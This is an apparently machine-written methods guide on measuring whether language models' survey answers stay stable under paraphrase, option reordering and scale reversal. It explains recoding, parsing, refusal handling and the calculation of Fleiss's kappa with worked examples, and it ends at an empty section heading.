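# Testing whether a language model's answers survive paraphrase, scale reversal and option reordering, using Fleiss's kappa

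## What it means for a model's answer to be stable

Researchers often use large language models to answer closed questions, which have a fixed list of permitted answers. A model's answer is stable if it keeps the same meaning when researchers reword the question, reorder the options or reverse the answer scale. To test this, they give the model several equivalent forms of each question and measure how much its answers agree. One common measure is Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement among human judges that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

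### One question in four versions

The World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, asks people how important family is in their life. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tests nine models on this question and 61 others from the survey, first in the original form and then with changes such as a paraphrase or a reversed list of options. The table below varies the family question similarly, with invented replies. The options are always lettered A to D in the order they are listed.

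| Version | Question | Options, from A to D | Reply | Meaning of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How important is family in your life? | very important; rather important; not very important; not important at all | A | very important |
| Paraphrase | What importance does family have in your life? | as in the original | A | very important |
| Option reordering | as in the original | rather important; not important at all; very important; not very important | A | rather important |
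| Scale reversal | as in the original | not important at all; not very important; rather important; very important | D | very important |

The letters can't be compared directly, because "A" appears in three rows with two different meanings, and the "D" in the last row means the same as the "A" in the first. The researcher first has to translate each reply back to the meaning of the option, a step called recoding. After recoding, the model has changed its answer once, under option reordering. The four versions form six pairs, three of which agree.

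The question about family, which the model answers repeatedly, is the *item*. Each way of presenting it is a *version*, and all versions of an item are meant to have the same meaning. Categorical answers, such as the candidates in an election, have no natural order, so a researcher can shuffle them but has no scale to reverse. Ordered answers lie on a scale, so a move from "very important" to "rather important" is a smaller change than a move to "not important at all". A simple count of matching answers treats both moves the same.

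Rewording a prompt can reverse a model's answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions, and varied only the short question that introduced each proposition. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answer reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and the answer of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, reversed on 14.

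### Who needs the test

The first group of users surveys models for values or political views. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes how these studies typically either apply a questionnaire's scoring key to the answers or compare the answers with data from human populations. Unstable answers can distort the results of both methods. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its economic score moved from -1.5 to -3.2 and its social score from -1.9 to -4.4. The most distant paraphrases produced scores further apart than those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

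Researchers can also mistake an effect of wording for an effect of something else they are studying. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how models' political placement shifts with the language of the questionnaire. GPT-3.5's shift between languages on the economic axis was 2.125 points with the official questionnaire but almost zero (-0.031) with a paraphrased one. The general pattern of differences between languages remained after paraphrasing.

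*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in models, reversed the order of its answer options and found that the mean closed-question score across models rose by only 0.03 on a scale from -1 to +1. This does not show that individual answers were stable, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean.

A second group uses models to simulate human respondents. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight models descriptions of 4,270 real participants in a 2016 American election study, one participant at a time, and had the models predict each person's vote. An item here is one question put to one simulated person, so a single question yields 4,270 items. Each item came in four versions, with the options either written out or indexed by a label, and in either original or reversed order.

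Ahnert and colleagues point out that perfect agreement may not be desirable when predicting a person's vote, because a short description often doesn't determine how the person would vote. This is a reasonable point about uncertainty in the prediction, but it is a weaker justification for an effect of option order, since the order carries no information about the person.

The third group uses models to label text. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, had a model label tweets by United States senators, for example by whether each one used populist language. Each tweet is an item, and the versions are rewordings of the instruction. If the labels change between equivalent instructions, another team that words the prompt slightly differently will get different data. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large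 Language Models* (2024) therefore recommends writing several paraphrases of the prompt and comparing the results on a subset of the texts.

How much testing a project needs depends on the claim researchers want to make. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires evidence of stability whenever the model is the object of study or stands in for people. When the model is a tool, he requires it for repeated or large-scale use, such as classifying text, but not for a one-off task, such as writing the materials for a single experiment.

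### Where the idea comes from

Survey researchers and psychologists developed these checks for people. They call the consistency of a measurement its reliability. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same person takes the same test again. Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores across different forms of a test that are meant to measure the same thing. A tester can measure a language model's test-retest reliability by sending the same prompt several times, and its parallel-forms reliability by sending prompts that differ in wording or format but have the same meaning.

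*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives, for comparison, test-retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a well-established personality questionnaire for people. Reliability also limits how useful a measurement can be, because the observed correlation between a test score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the correlation cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the researcher measures the outcome perfectly.

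People are sensitive to the order of options too. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed a psychological explanation and tested it in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Respondents chose the three most desirable qualities in a child from a card listing 13. Different groups saw the qualities in different orders, a design called a split ballot, and people favoured those near the top of the card. Part of the explanation is that many people stop at the first acceptable answer instead of searching the whole list for the best one. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people tend to favour the later ones instead.

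Survey researchers use a split ballot, which gives each version of a question to a different group, because someone who has just answered a question about family will recognise a second version of it. This lets them compare groups, but not learn whether a given individual would have changed their answer. A model that starts each session with no memory of the last can answer every version of every item, so researchers can compare a single respondent's answers.

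According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Coda-Forno and colleagues gave an anxiety questionnaire to 12 models in 2023, using alternate forms and shuffled answer options, and judged the reliability acceptable for six.

The human findings are a poor guide to what models will do, though. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that none of the models it tested, including Llama 2 70B, consistently followed the known human patterns. Every model's answers also shifted significantly under changes that people usually ignore, such as typing errors. Rupprecht and colleagues expected models to prefer early options in written lists, but found that they preferred the last option.

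### One model as several raters

Statistics such as Fleiss's kappa normally measure agreement among human raters. For example, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to assign political statements to policy areas. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. The scores ranged from 0.58 for "law and order" to 0.88 for "restrictive migration policy", so the annotators evidently found "law and order" harder to agree on.

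The data in such a study form a grid, with a row for each item, a column for each annotator, and a category in each cell. The stability test uses the same grid, but with a column for each version of the questions instead of each annotator. The first column holds the model's answers to the original questions, the second its answers to the paraphrases, and so on, all recoded. The same calculation then measures how far the model's answers agree across versions.

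*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) put moral dilemmas to two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, in five paraphrases and 14 languages, and reported an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.56 as "inter-paraphrase agreement". Ahnert and colleagues also applied Fleiss's kappa to their four answer formats. Barrie and colleagues treated each reworded prompt, or each repeated run of one prompt, as a rater and used a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha.

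The comparison with human raters is only partial, as Barrie and colleagues acknowledge. When three annotators judge a text separately, their agreement is some evidence that the label is reasonable. Agreement across four versions of a prompt is weaker evidence, because all four go to the same model and any error built into it can appear in every answer. Low agreement is also harder to interpret with a model, because it is difficult to tell whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks the ability to answer it. With trained human annotators, a researcher can often rule out incompetence and look for the fault in the instructions or the data.

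### Stability, correctness and confidence

A stable answer can be wrong. For example, a model that misreads irony may label the same sarcastic tweet as sincere however the instruction is worded. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading every time but gives little information about the water's temperature. He also notes that biases from a model's training data push scores in a constant direction, so they do not lower reliability.

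Opinion questions usually have no correct answer to check against, but a model's answer may still not match what the model does elsewhere. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of its questionnaire but, as its title indicates, the models' descriptions of themselves diverged from their behaviour.

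Confidence is also different from stability. Here, a model is confident when it gives one answer a high probability under a particular prompt, so that repeated runs nearly always produce the same reply. This doesn't show how the model would answer a different prompt. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), a GPT model of the time gave almost uniform answers to certain questions over many runs. The researchers then reversed the answer options and counted an answer as robust if at least 90% of runs still gave it. A third of the answers fell short of that threshold. On one question, a choice between cash and a kiss from a movie star, only 54% of the runs kept the original preference for the kiss.

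Studies therefore need to measure the two properties separately. Rupprecht and colleagues sent every prompt 25 times. They measured consistency by the spread of answers to one prompt, and robustness by the difference between the answers to the original and the altered prompt. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) shows that models can be consistent without being robust. Repeated tests gave highly reliable profiles, but the profiles shifted when the language of the test changed.

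### The same answer to every question

A model can also look stable because its answers don't depend on the question. If it always picks the option labeled A, reordering the options will expose this, since A then stands for something else. But if it always outputs "agree", or always outputs "No", its recoded answer will be the same for every paraphrase and every order of the options.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether taking a certain action would be wise, then reversed the question by asking, for instance, whether the action would be a mistake. A model that responds to the content should change its answer when the question is reversed. Some models mostly answered No to both versions, saying Yes to 15–20% of the questions about what was wise and, with one exception, to 9–26% of the reversed ones. When a No to a reversed question was counted as favouring action, the same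 models appeared to favour action 15–20% of the time under the first wording and roughly 75–90% under the reversed wordings.

Models behave similarly on questionnaires. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested 17 models and found that most answered inconsistently when a statement was replaced by its negation. A test that uses only paraphrases cannot detect this, so Ceron and colleagues also included negated and opposite statements.

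A strong preference for one answer also inflates the simplest measure of stability, the percentage of answers that match. Suppose a model answers two versions of each item at random, choosing "agree" 90% of the time and "disagree" 10% of the time regardless of the question. It will answer "agree" to both versions with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "disagree" to both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On average, its answers will match on 82% of the items, even though they don't depend on what the items say.

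Adding more versions does not solve the problem. With four versions, each pair still agrees 82% of the time, and about 66% of the items (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) receive the same answer in all four. The agreement expected by chance also varies between questionnaires. If a model picks at random with equal probability, its answers to two versions of an item match 50% of the time with two options and 20% of the time with five. An agreement of 82% could therefore come from pure noise in one study and from a fairly stable model in another.

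Fleiss's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing by one minus chance agreement. The random model with the 90% preference scores about zero. A model whose answers also match on 82% of the items, but are split equally between "agree" and "disagree", scores 0.64.

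## Writing equivalent versions of a question and recording the answers

To test stability, the researcher writes equivalent versions of each question, sends each version to the model in a fresh conversation, and recodes every reply as one of the permitted answers in a table. A mistake at any of these steps can make a stable model look unstable or an unstable model look stable.

### Paraphrases

Researchers often have a language model write the paraphrases. Rupprecht and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model for five rewordings of each of 53,966 benchmark questions and dropped the 31 that the model refused to rewrite. *RoParQ* (2025) took one paraphrase from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and another from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result depends less on one model's style.

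A paraphrase has to fit the answer options, so whoever writes it needs to see them. A writer might naturally reword "How important is family in your life?" as "Is family important in your life?", but the new question calls for a yes or no, while the options are degrees of importance. If the model then changes its answer, the mismatch may be the cause.

Small changes of scope or strength are harder to spot. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) excluded pairs in which, for example, "everyone" had replaced "citizens" or "necessary" had replaced "should", and kept 89 of 108 pairs for its main scores. The researchers fixed the list of exclusions before they saw any model results, so the models' answers couldn't influence which pairs they dropped. They also scored all 108 pairs as a check, and note that this kind of screen doesn't replace independent human ratings.

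For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs, seeing only the original question and the paraphrase. A paraphrase passed if most of its raters agreed that it did not add, remove or change key entities, relations, conditions or the intent of the question. Between 83% and 98% of the paraphrases passed, depending on the model that wrote them. At 83%, about one paraphrase in six changes the question, so a model may be right to answer it differently. These criteria were meant for factual questions. For opinion questions, raters should also check that the strength of the claim is unchanged.

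Rupprecht and colleagues checked all their paraphrases by hand and corrected errors, but acknowledge that several raters would have been better.

Some changes of wording, such as negation, belong in a separate test. Negating a statement reverses its meaning, and reversing the model's answer afterwards does not fully correct for this. For example, someone who finds a policy merely acceptable can disagree both that it is good and that it is bad.

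A leading phrase adds content to the original question. Rupprecht and colleagues appended a plea that the answer was very important to their research and that the model had better not refuse. They grouped this plea with the changes meant to bias answers, separately from the paraphrases. Two 2024 models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B, refused more often after the plea. Adding a middle category to the scale also makes it a different test, since "neutral" has no counterpart in the original options.

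### Orders of the options

In a full permutation, the researcher presents the answer options in every possible order. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so each question needs 24 prompts, including the original. Five options need 120, which is often too many for a long questionnaire.

Cyclic rotation needs only four prompts for four options. The researcher moves the first option to the end each time, giving the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every option appears once in every position. But the options mostly keep their neighbours. For example, B directly follows A in three of the four orders. If the model's choice of an option depends on which one comes just before it, rotation will largely fail to detect this.

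Simple reversal needs two prompts, ABCD and DCBA. It can detect a strong bias towards the first or last option. However, each option appears in at most two positions, and with an odd number of options the middle one never moves. A random sample of orders is a compromise between these designs. *RoParQ* used eight random orders for each wording.

The researcher also has to decide how to label the reordered options. If the first option is always labeled A, a model that keeps choosing it may have a position preference (a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list) or a label preference (a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or number). *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) left the labels out, which rules out a label preference. Researchers can instead vary position and label independently, as the next designs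 do for a numbered scale.

### Reversing a scale

"Reversing the scale" can mean three things when the options are numbered. The table shows each one for the question about the importance of family.

| Version | Options in the order listed | Place of "very important" | Number of "very important" | Recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 = very important; 2 = rather important; 3 = not very important; 4 = not important at all | first | 1 | none |
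| List reversed | 4 = not important at all; 3 = not very important; 2 = rather important; 1 = very important | last | 1 | none |
| Numbering reversed | 4 = very important; 3 = rather important; 2 = not very important; 1 = not important at all | first | 4 | 5 minus the answer |
| Both reversed | 1 = not important at all; 2 = not very important; 3 = rather important; 4 = very important | last | 4 | 5 minus the answer |

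When the researcher reverses the list but keeps each number with its meaning, only the positions change, so a different answer points to a position preference. When the researcher reverses the numbering and leaves the words in place, only the numbers attached to the meanings change, so a different answer points to an effect of the numbers. Reversing both produces the prompt that looks most natural, because the numbers still run upwards from 1, but a different answer could then come from either effect or both.

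The separation is not perfect. Both single reversals list the numbers from 4 down to 1, an unusual format that might itself affect the answers. The meaning people attach to numbers can also matter. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites a 2007 study by Tourangeau and colleagues in which respondents gave more positive answers when a seven-point scale ran from -3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7. A model might similarly treat a high number as "more" of something, so a change of answer after renumbering may not reflect a preference for a particular digit.

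Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, used all four arrangements on a seven-point scale of agreement with moral statements. They added two versions with the options in words only, one running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and one in the opposite order. Reversing a scale without numbers changes only the positions of the options. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also reversed word-only scales.

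### Recoding an answer

For a scale numbered from 1 to K, the rule for a version with reversed numbers is:

new code = K + 1 − old code

Suppose the model replies "2" to the version with both reversals, where 2 means "not very important". The scale has four points, so the new code is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, which is the number for "not very important" in the original version.

To convert a reversed answer back to the original scale, the researcher subtracts it from the sum of the scale's lowest and highest numbers. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed and relabeled the options of a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 3, so it subtracted each reversed answer from 3. No formula works for shuffled options that have no natural order, so the researcher needs to save the order shown in each prompt and look up which option the chosen letter stood for.

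The recoding rule is easy to apply to the wrong version. If only the order of the list is reversed, "1" still means "very important" and needs no recoding. On a four-point scale, subtracting it from 5 would make a stable answer look like a move from one end to the other. Midpoint answers on an odd-numbered scale don't reveal this mistake, because recoding leaves them unchanged (on a seven-point scale, 8 − 4 = 4).

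Some studies average the recoded answers, as Marraffini and colleagues did across their six versions to cancel out the bias from any one prompt. Averaging can improve an estimate of the model's overall position, but opposite changes cancel out in an average, so a stability test needs the separate answers.

### Changing one factor or several

Suppose a researcher has five wordings of a question and four option orders. Changing one factor at a time takes eight prompts: the original, four paraphrases in the original order, and three new orders with the original wording. A crossed design combines every wording with every order, which takes 5 × 4 = 20 prompts. *RoParQ* crossed its three wordings with eight orders, for 24 prompts per question.

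The smaller design measures the effect of order under only one wording. It can therefore miss a model that keeps its answer when either the wording or the order changes, but gives a different answer when both change. Rupprecht and colleagues changed one factor at a time, then added a condition that combined a paraphrase with reversed options. For eight of their nine models, this combination reduced robustness more than any single change.

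The original, the paraphrase, the reversal and the combined condition form a small crossed design. However, Rupprecht and colleagues describe the numbers as staying in place in the simple reversal, so that 1 becomes "not important", but as moving with their labels in the combined condition. If they ran the conditions this way, these two conditions also differ in how the options are numbered.

A crossed design also lets the researcher break down agreement by type of change. Two wordings and two orders give four versions, which form six pairs. Two pairs differ only in wording, two only in order, and two in both. A single figure for all six pairs would mix these effects, so it helps to calculate agreement for each group separately.

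### Turning a reply into an answer

An elicitation method turns a model's output into one category. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods. Several use tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, each with a probability.

| Type | Method | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | First-token probabilities | The researcher compares the probabilities of the options at the first token of the reply |
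| | First-token restricted | The same, but the model can output only tokens that belong to a permitted option |
| | Answer prefix | The reply begins with the fixed words "My answer is", and the researcher reads the probabilities of the next token |
| Forced valid choice | Restricted choice | The software lets the model output only one of the permitted options |
| | Restricted reasoning | The model first writes out its reasoning, then has to give a permitted option |
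| | Verbalized distribution | The model writes down a probability for every option |
| Open text | Open-ended classification | The model replies freely, and in a second step the same model picks the matching option |
| | Open-ended distribution | The same, but the second step gives each option a probability |

When a method yields probabilities for several options, the researcher can take the most probable option as the answer. The method can greatly affect Fleiss's kappa, so all versions of an item need the same method.

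A researcher can also let the model write text and then use fixed rules to find the answer in it, a step called parsing. Rupprecht and colleagues told their models to reply with only the label, then used a search pattern to find it. The pattern extracted the correct label from every reply in their validation sample, while the language models they tried for this were right 77% to 97.5% of the time. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) also found that simple word matching beat the small neural classifiers they had trained.

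Their matching rule scores each option by the share of its words that appear in the reply, and leaves the reply unclassified if the top scores tie. If the options for the family question had no numbers, the reply "not very important" would produce a tie between that option and "very important", because it contains every word of both. The reply "very important" would not produce a tie. The parser would then lose answers from only one part of the scale, so it's worth testing a parser on the actual options.

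Scale reversal creates another problem for parsers. If a model replies "1. very important" when 1 stands for "not important at all", the number and the words contradict each other. A parser that reads only the number would record that the model had switched to the opposite answer. Stroligo and colleagues class such a reply as inconclusive.

Comparing the token probabilities of only the permitted options always produces an answer, but that answer may be meaningless. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the option number with the highest score at the answer position as the model's answer. They tested three base models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B), which are trained only to continue text. All three chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers concluded that these outputs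 could not be interpreted as value preferences, because the models had not learned the answer format, and excluded them from the analysis.

### Refusals and invalid answers

Some replies contain no usable answer. The model may refuse, name two options or write about something else. In the study by Rupprecht and colleagues, 96% of replies were valid on average, but only 83.6% of those from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. Failures can also cluster by topic. When asked about elections, Qwen 2.5 7B gave no answer on the scale in 91.3% of cases, even with the original wording.

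The format of a question affects how often models refuse to answer it. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave personality questionnaires to eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. On the Big Five Inventory, the models refused an average of 53.9% of the questions when they could reply freely and 30.8% in multiple-choice form. Forcing a model to choose a valid answer eliminates refusals only by making them impossible, so the table may record an ordinary answer where the model would otherwise have declined to give one.

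Researchers can count refusals as a separate category, treat them as missing data or exclude the affected results. The choice can change the agreement figure considerably. Suppose a model is given two versions of 100 items and refuses 20 items in each version. Of the items it answers both times, 75% match, so agreement is 75% if every item with a refusal is excluded. If refusals count as a category, agreement is 80% when the model refuses the same 20 items both times and 45% when it refuses no item twice.

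- If it refuses the same 20 items both times, it answers 80 items twice and 60 of these match. With refusals as missing data, agreement is 60/80 = 75%. With refusals as a category, the 20 repeated refusals also count as matches, and agreement is 80/100 = 80%.
- If it refuses a different 20 items each time, it answers 60 items twice and 45 of these match. With refusals as missing data, agreement is again 45/60 = 75%. With refusals as a category, it falls to 45/100 = 45%.

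Treating refusals as missing data hides whether the model refuses consistently across versions of a question. Counting refusals as a separate category shows this, but it also changes the chance agreement, and a model that refuses nearly everything will have high observed agreement. If "don't know" is one of the listed options, it is a valid answer and should have its own code, separate from replies that the parser couldn't read.

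The standard form of Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of answers for every item, so one invalid reply can remove a whole item. If 5% of replies are invalid at random, only about 81% of items (0.95⁴) have a valid answer in all four versions. In practice, invalid replies are rarely random, and the remaining items may be the ones that are easiest for the model to answer.

Ahnert and colleagues left out of their kappa table any result with more than 10% invalid answers. This keeps combinations of model and method that fail badly from distorting the averages, but it also means that a method that often fails is judged only on the cases where it worked. Readers can allow for this if the researcher reports the share of invalid answers for each version, and ideally the agreement with and without those answers.

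A researcher should also set refusal codes aside before recoding answers from a reversed scale. Marraffini and colleagues coded a refusal as 0 on their scale from 1 to 7, and a script that applied the reversal rule to every number would turn that 0 into 8 − 0 = 8.

### What the QSTN software automates

Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, present an open-source Python package that handles most of this procedure, with a graphical interface for people who don't program. The user uploads a questionnaire and chooses the changes to make. The software can:

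- shuffle or reverse the questions and the answer options
- switch between labels such as A/B/C, 1/2/3 and i/ii/iii
- paraphrase a question, replace words with synonyms or add typing errors
- remove the refusal option, or add or remove a middle category
- collect answers through token probabilities, forced valid choices or open text, and parse the replies.

Not all the changes on the list preserve an item's meaning, so the user has to choose among them. The user also has to recode the answers to reversed items, because in the reversal that Kreutner and colleagues describe, the numbers stay in place while the labels switch ends, as in the "both reversed" version above. At the time of publication, the software did not support base models.

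QSTN can ask each question in a new conversation, ask the questions one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in a single prompt. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default when a model simulates survey participants. With Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, the single prompt took about 1 hour 35 minutes, compared with 3 hours 22 minutes for separate conversations, and matched the distribution of human answers slightly better. Separate conversations are safer for a stability test, because the model can repeat its first answer if two versions of an item share a conversation.

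### The finished table

The table below shows invented answers to six items in four versions, recoded so that 1 always means "very important" and 4 "not important at all". For religion, the model replied "4" to all four versions, but under reversed numbering a 4 means "very important", so the table shows a 1 there. The researcher should keep the raw replies and the exact prompts in a separate file, so that anyone who finds a recoding mistake can correct it without running the model again.

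| Item: importance of | Original | Paraphrase | List reversed | Numbering reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friends | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leisure time | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Politics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Religion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

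## Computing Fleiss's kappa for one model

To calculate Fleiss's kappa, the researcher first counts how many times each answer appears in each row of the finished table. The answers for friends were 2, 1, 2 and 2, so the counts for that row are one "very important" and three "rather important". The rest of the calculation uses only these counts.

### From two raters to many

Fleiss's kappa corrects for chance with the same formula as several older statistics for two raters, including Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954), Scott's pi (1955) and Cohen's kappa (1960). These statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

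*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares the three on a small example. Two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. One labels 30 as statements and the other 40, and they agree on 70 utterances.

| Coefficient | Assumption about chance | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | every category is equally likely | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | 0.40 |
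| Scott's pi | both raters follow the combined shares, 35% and 65% | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa | each rater follows their own shares | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.35 |

S sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, so Scott objected that a researcher can raise S by adding categories nobody uses. His pi instead calculates chance agreement from the share of the raters' actual answers that falls in each category.

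*Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended the method to any fixed number of raters. In its example, six raters assigned one of five psychiatric diagnoses to each of 30 patients. The irr package for the statistics program R includes these data (R Documentation, *diagnoses {irr}*), so anyone who writes their own script can check its result against the package's.

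With two raters, Fleiss's kappa gives the same result as Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa (Gwet, 2020, *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*), so its name is misleading.

The six raters didn't have to be the same people for every patient. This suits a test with paraphrases, because the first paraphrase of the question about family and the first paraphrase of the question about work are different sentences and don't correspond to the same rater.

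The counts do not record which version received which answer, so kappa can't show whether one version, such as the reversed scale, causes most of the disagreement. The researcher needs the full table to find that out.

### The formula

The calculation needs three symbols:

- N is the number of items.
- n is the number of versions of each item.
- n_ij is the number of versions of item i that the model answered with category j.

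The n versions of an item form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If n_ij of them received answer j, those versions form n_ij(n_ij − 1)/2 matching pairs. The agreement for one item, P_i, is the number of matching pairs in all categories divided by the total number of pairs. The halves cancel, and the counts for an item add up to n, so the formula simplifies to:

P_i = (sum over j of n_ij² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Observed agreement, P, is the average of P_i over all N items.

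For chance agreement, the researcher puts all N × n answers together and works out the share of each category, p_j. If two answers came independently from this pool, both would fall in category j with probability p_j × p_j. Adding this up over the categories gives chance agreement:

P_e = sum over j of p_j²

Fleiss's kappa is then:

kappa = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

### Five questions in four versions

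Suppose a model answers five questions in four versions each, and every answer is "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" after recoding. Here N = 5 and n = 4, so n(n − 1) = 12.

| Question | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | P_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | (16 − 4)/12 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | (16 − 4)/12 = 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | (9 + 1 − 4)/12 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | (16 − 4)/12 = 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (4 + 4 − 4)/12 = 0.333 |
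| Total | 13 | 1 | 6 | |

Observed agreement is the average of the last column:

P = (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.333)/5 = 0.767

The 20 answers consist of 13 "agree", 1 "neutral" and 6 "disagree", so the shares are 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30. Chance agreement is:

P_e = 0.65² + 0.05² + 0.30² = 0.4225 + 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.515

The result is:

kappa = (0.767 − 0.515)/(1 − 0.515) = 0.252/0.485 = 0.52

In other words, the model's answers achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

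The model in the earlier table about the importance of family, friends and so on has almost the same kappa, even though its observed agreement is much lower. Two of the six items have P_i = 1 and the other four have P_i = 0.5, so observed agreement is 0.667. But the answers are spread over four categories, with totals of 9, 7, 5 and 3, so chance agreement is also low, at 0.285. Kappa is therefore (0.667 − 0.285)/(1 − 0.285) = 0.53.

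Fleiss's kappa, like a simple count of matches, does not measure how far an answer moved. One answer moved a single step on the friends question, and one moved across the whole scale on the religion question, but both questions have a P_i of 0.5.

### What the values mean

A kappa of 1 means that the model gave the same answer to all versions of each item, and that at least two items received different answers. If the model gives one answer to everything, P and P_e are both 1, so the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined. Some software will then print an error or a blank.

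A kappa of 0 means that two versions of the same item match exactly as often as two answers drawn at random from the pool. The versions can still match often. In the five-question example, kappa would be 0 if they matched 51.5% of the time.

A kappa below 0 means that the model's answers to different versions of the same item match less often than random answers would. For example, suppose a model always picks the first of two options, and the researcher lists "agree" first in two versions and "disagree" first in the other two. Every item then receives two "agree" and two "disagree" answers, so P is 0.333, P_e is 0.5, and kappa is −0.33. A clearly negative kappa suggests that the answers differ for a systematic reason, such as a position preference or a recoding mistake.

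This example also has the lowest kappa that four versions can produce. The lower limit is −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two versions, −0.33 for four and −0.11 for ten. It follows from the fact that the average of several squared numbers is never smaller than the square of their average:

1. The average count in category j is n × p_j, so the average of n_ij² over the items is at least n² × p_j².
2. Adding up the categories and putting the result into the formula for P gives P ≥ (n × P_e − 1)/(n − 1).
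3. Subtracting P_e from both sides gives P − P_e ≥ −(1 − P_e)/(n − 1).
4. Dividing by 1 − P_e gives kappa ≥ −1/(n − 1).

Kappa reaches the limit only when every item has the same counts. Some texts, including Artstein and Poesio, give the minimum as −P_e/(1 − P_e), which is the value when no answers match. That can happen with two raters but not with four versions and three categories, because at least two of the four answers must be the same.

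### What the chance model assumes

P_e is the agreement expected from a model that ignores the questions and draws every answer independently from the same distribution. The researcher estimates that distribution from the real model's answers, so P_e depends on the questionnaire as well as on the model. When one answer dominates, P_e is high, and kappa can be low even though most answers match.

Using one answer distribution for all versions helps a stability test distinguish position bias from random answering. With only two versions, original and reversed, the model that always picks the first option says "agree" to every item in the first and "disagree" to every item in the second. Observed agreement is 0. Fleiss's chance agreement is 0.5, since half of all answers are "agree", so kappa is −1. Cohen's method uses a separate distribution for each version, so chance agreement would be 1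 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Cohen's kappa would then be 0, the same as for a model that answers at random.

Artstein and Poesio interpret pi and Fleiss's kappa as estimating chance agreement between arbitrary raters, and Cohen's kappa as estimating it between the particular raters in the study. Paraphrases are more like arbitrary raters, because the researcher could have written many others and usually has no interest in the particular sentences used.

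### What counts as an item

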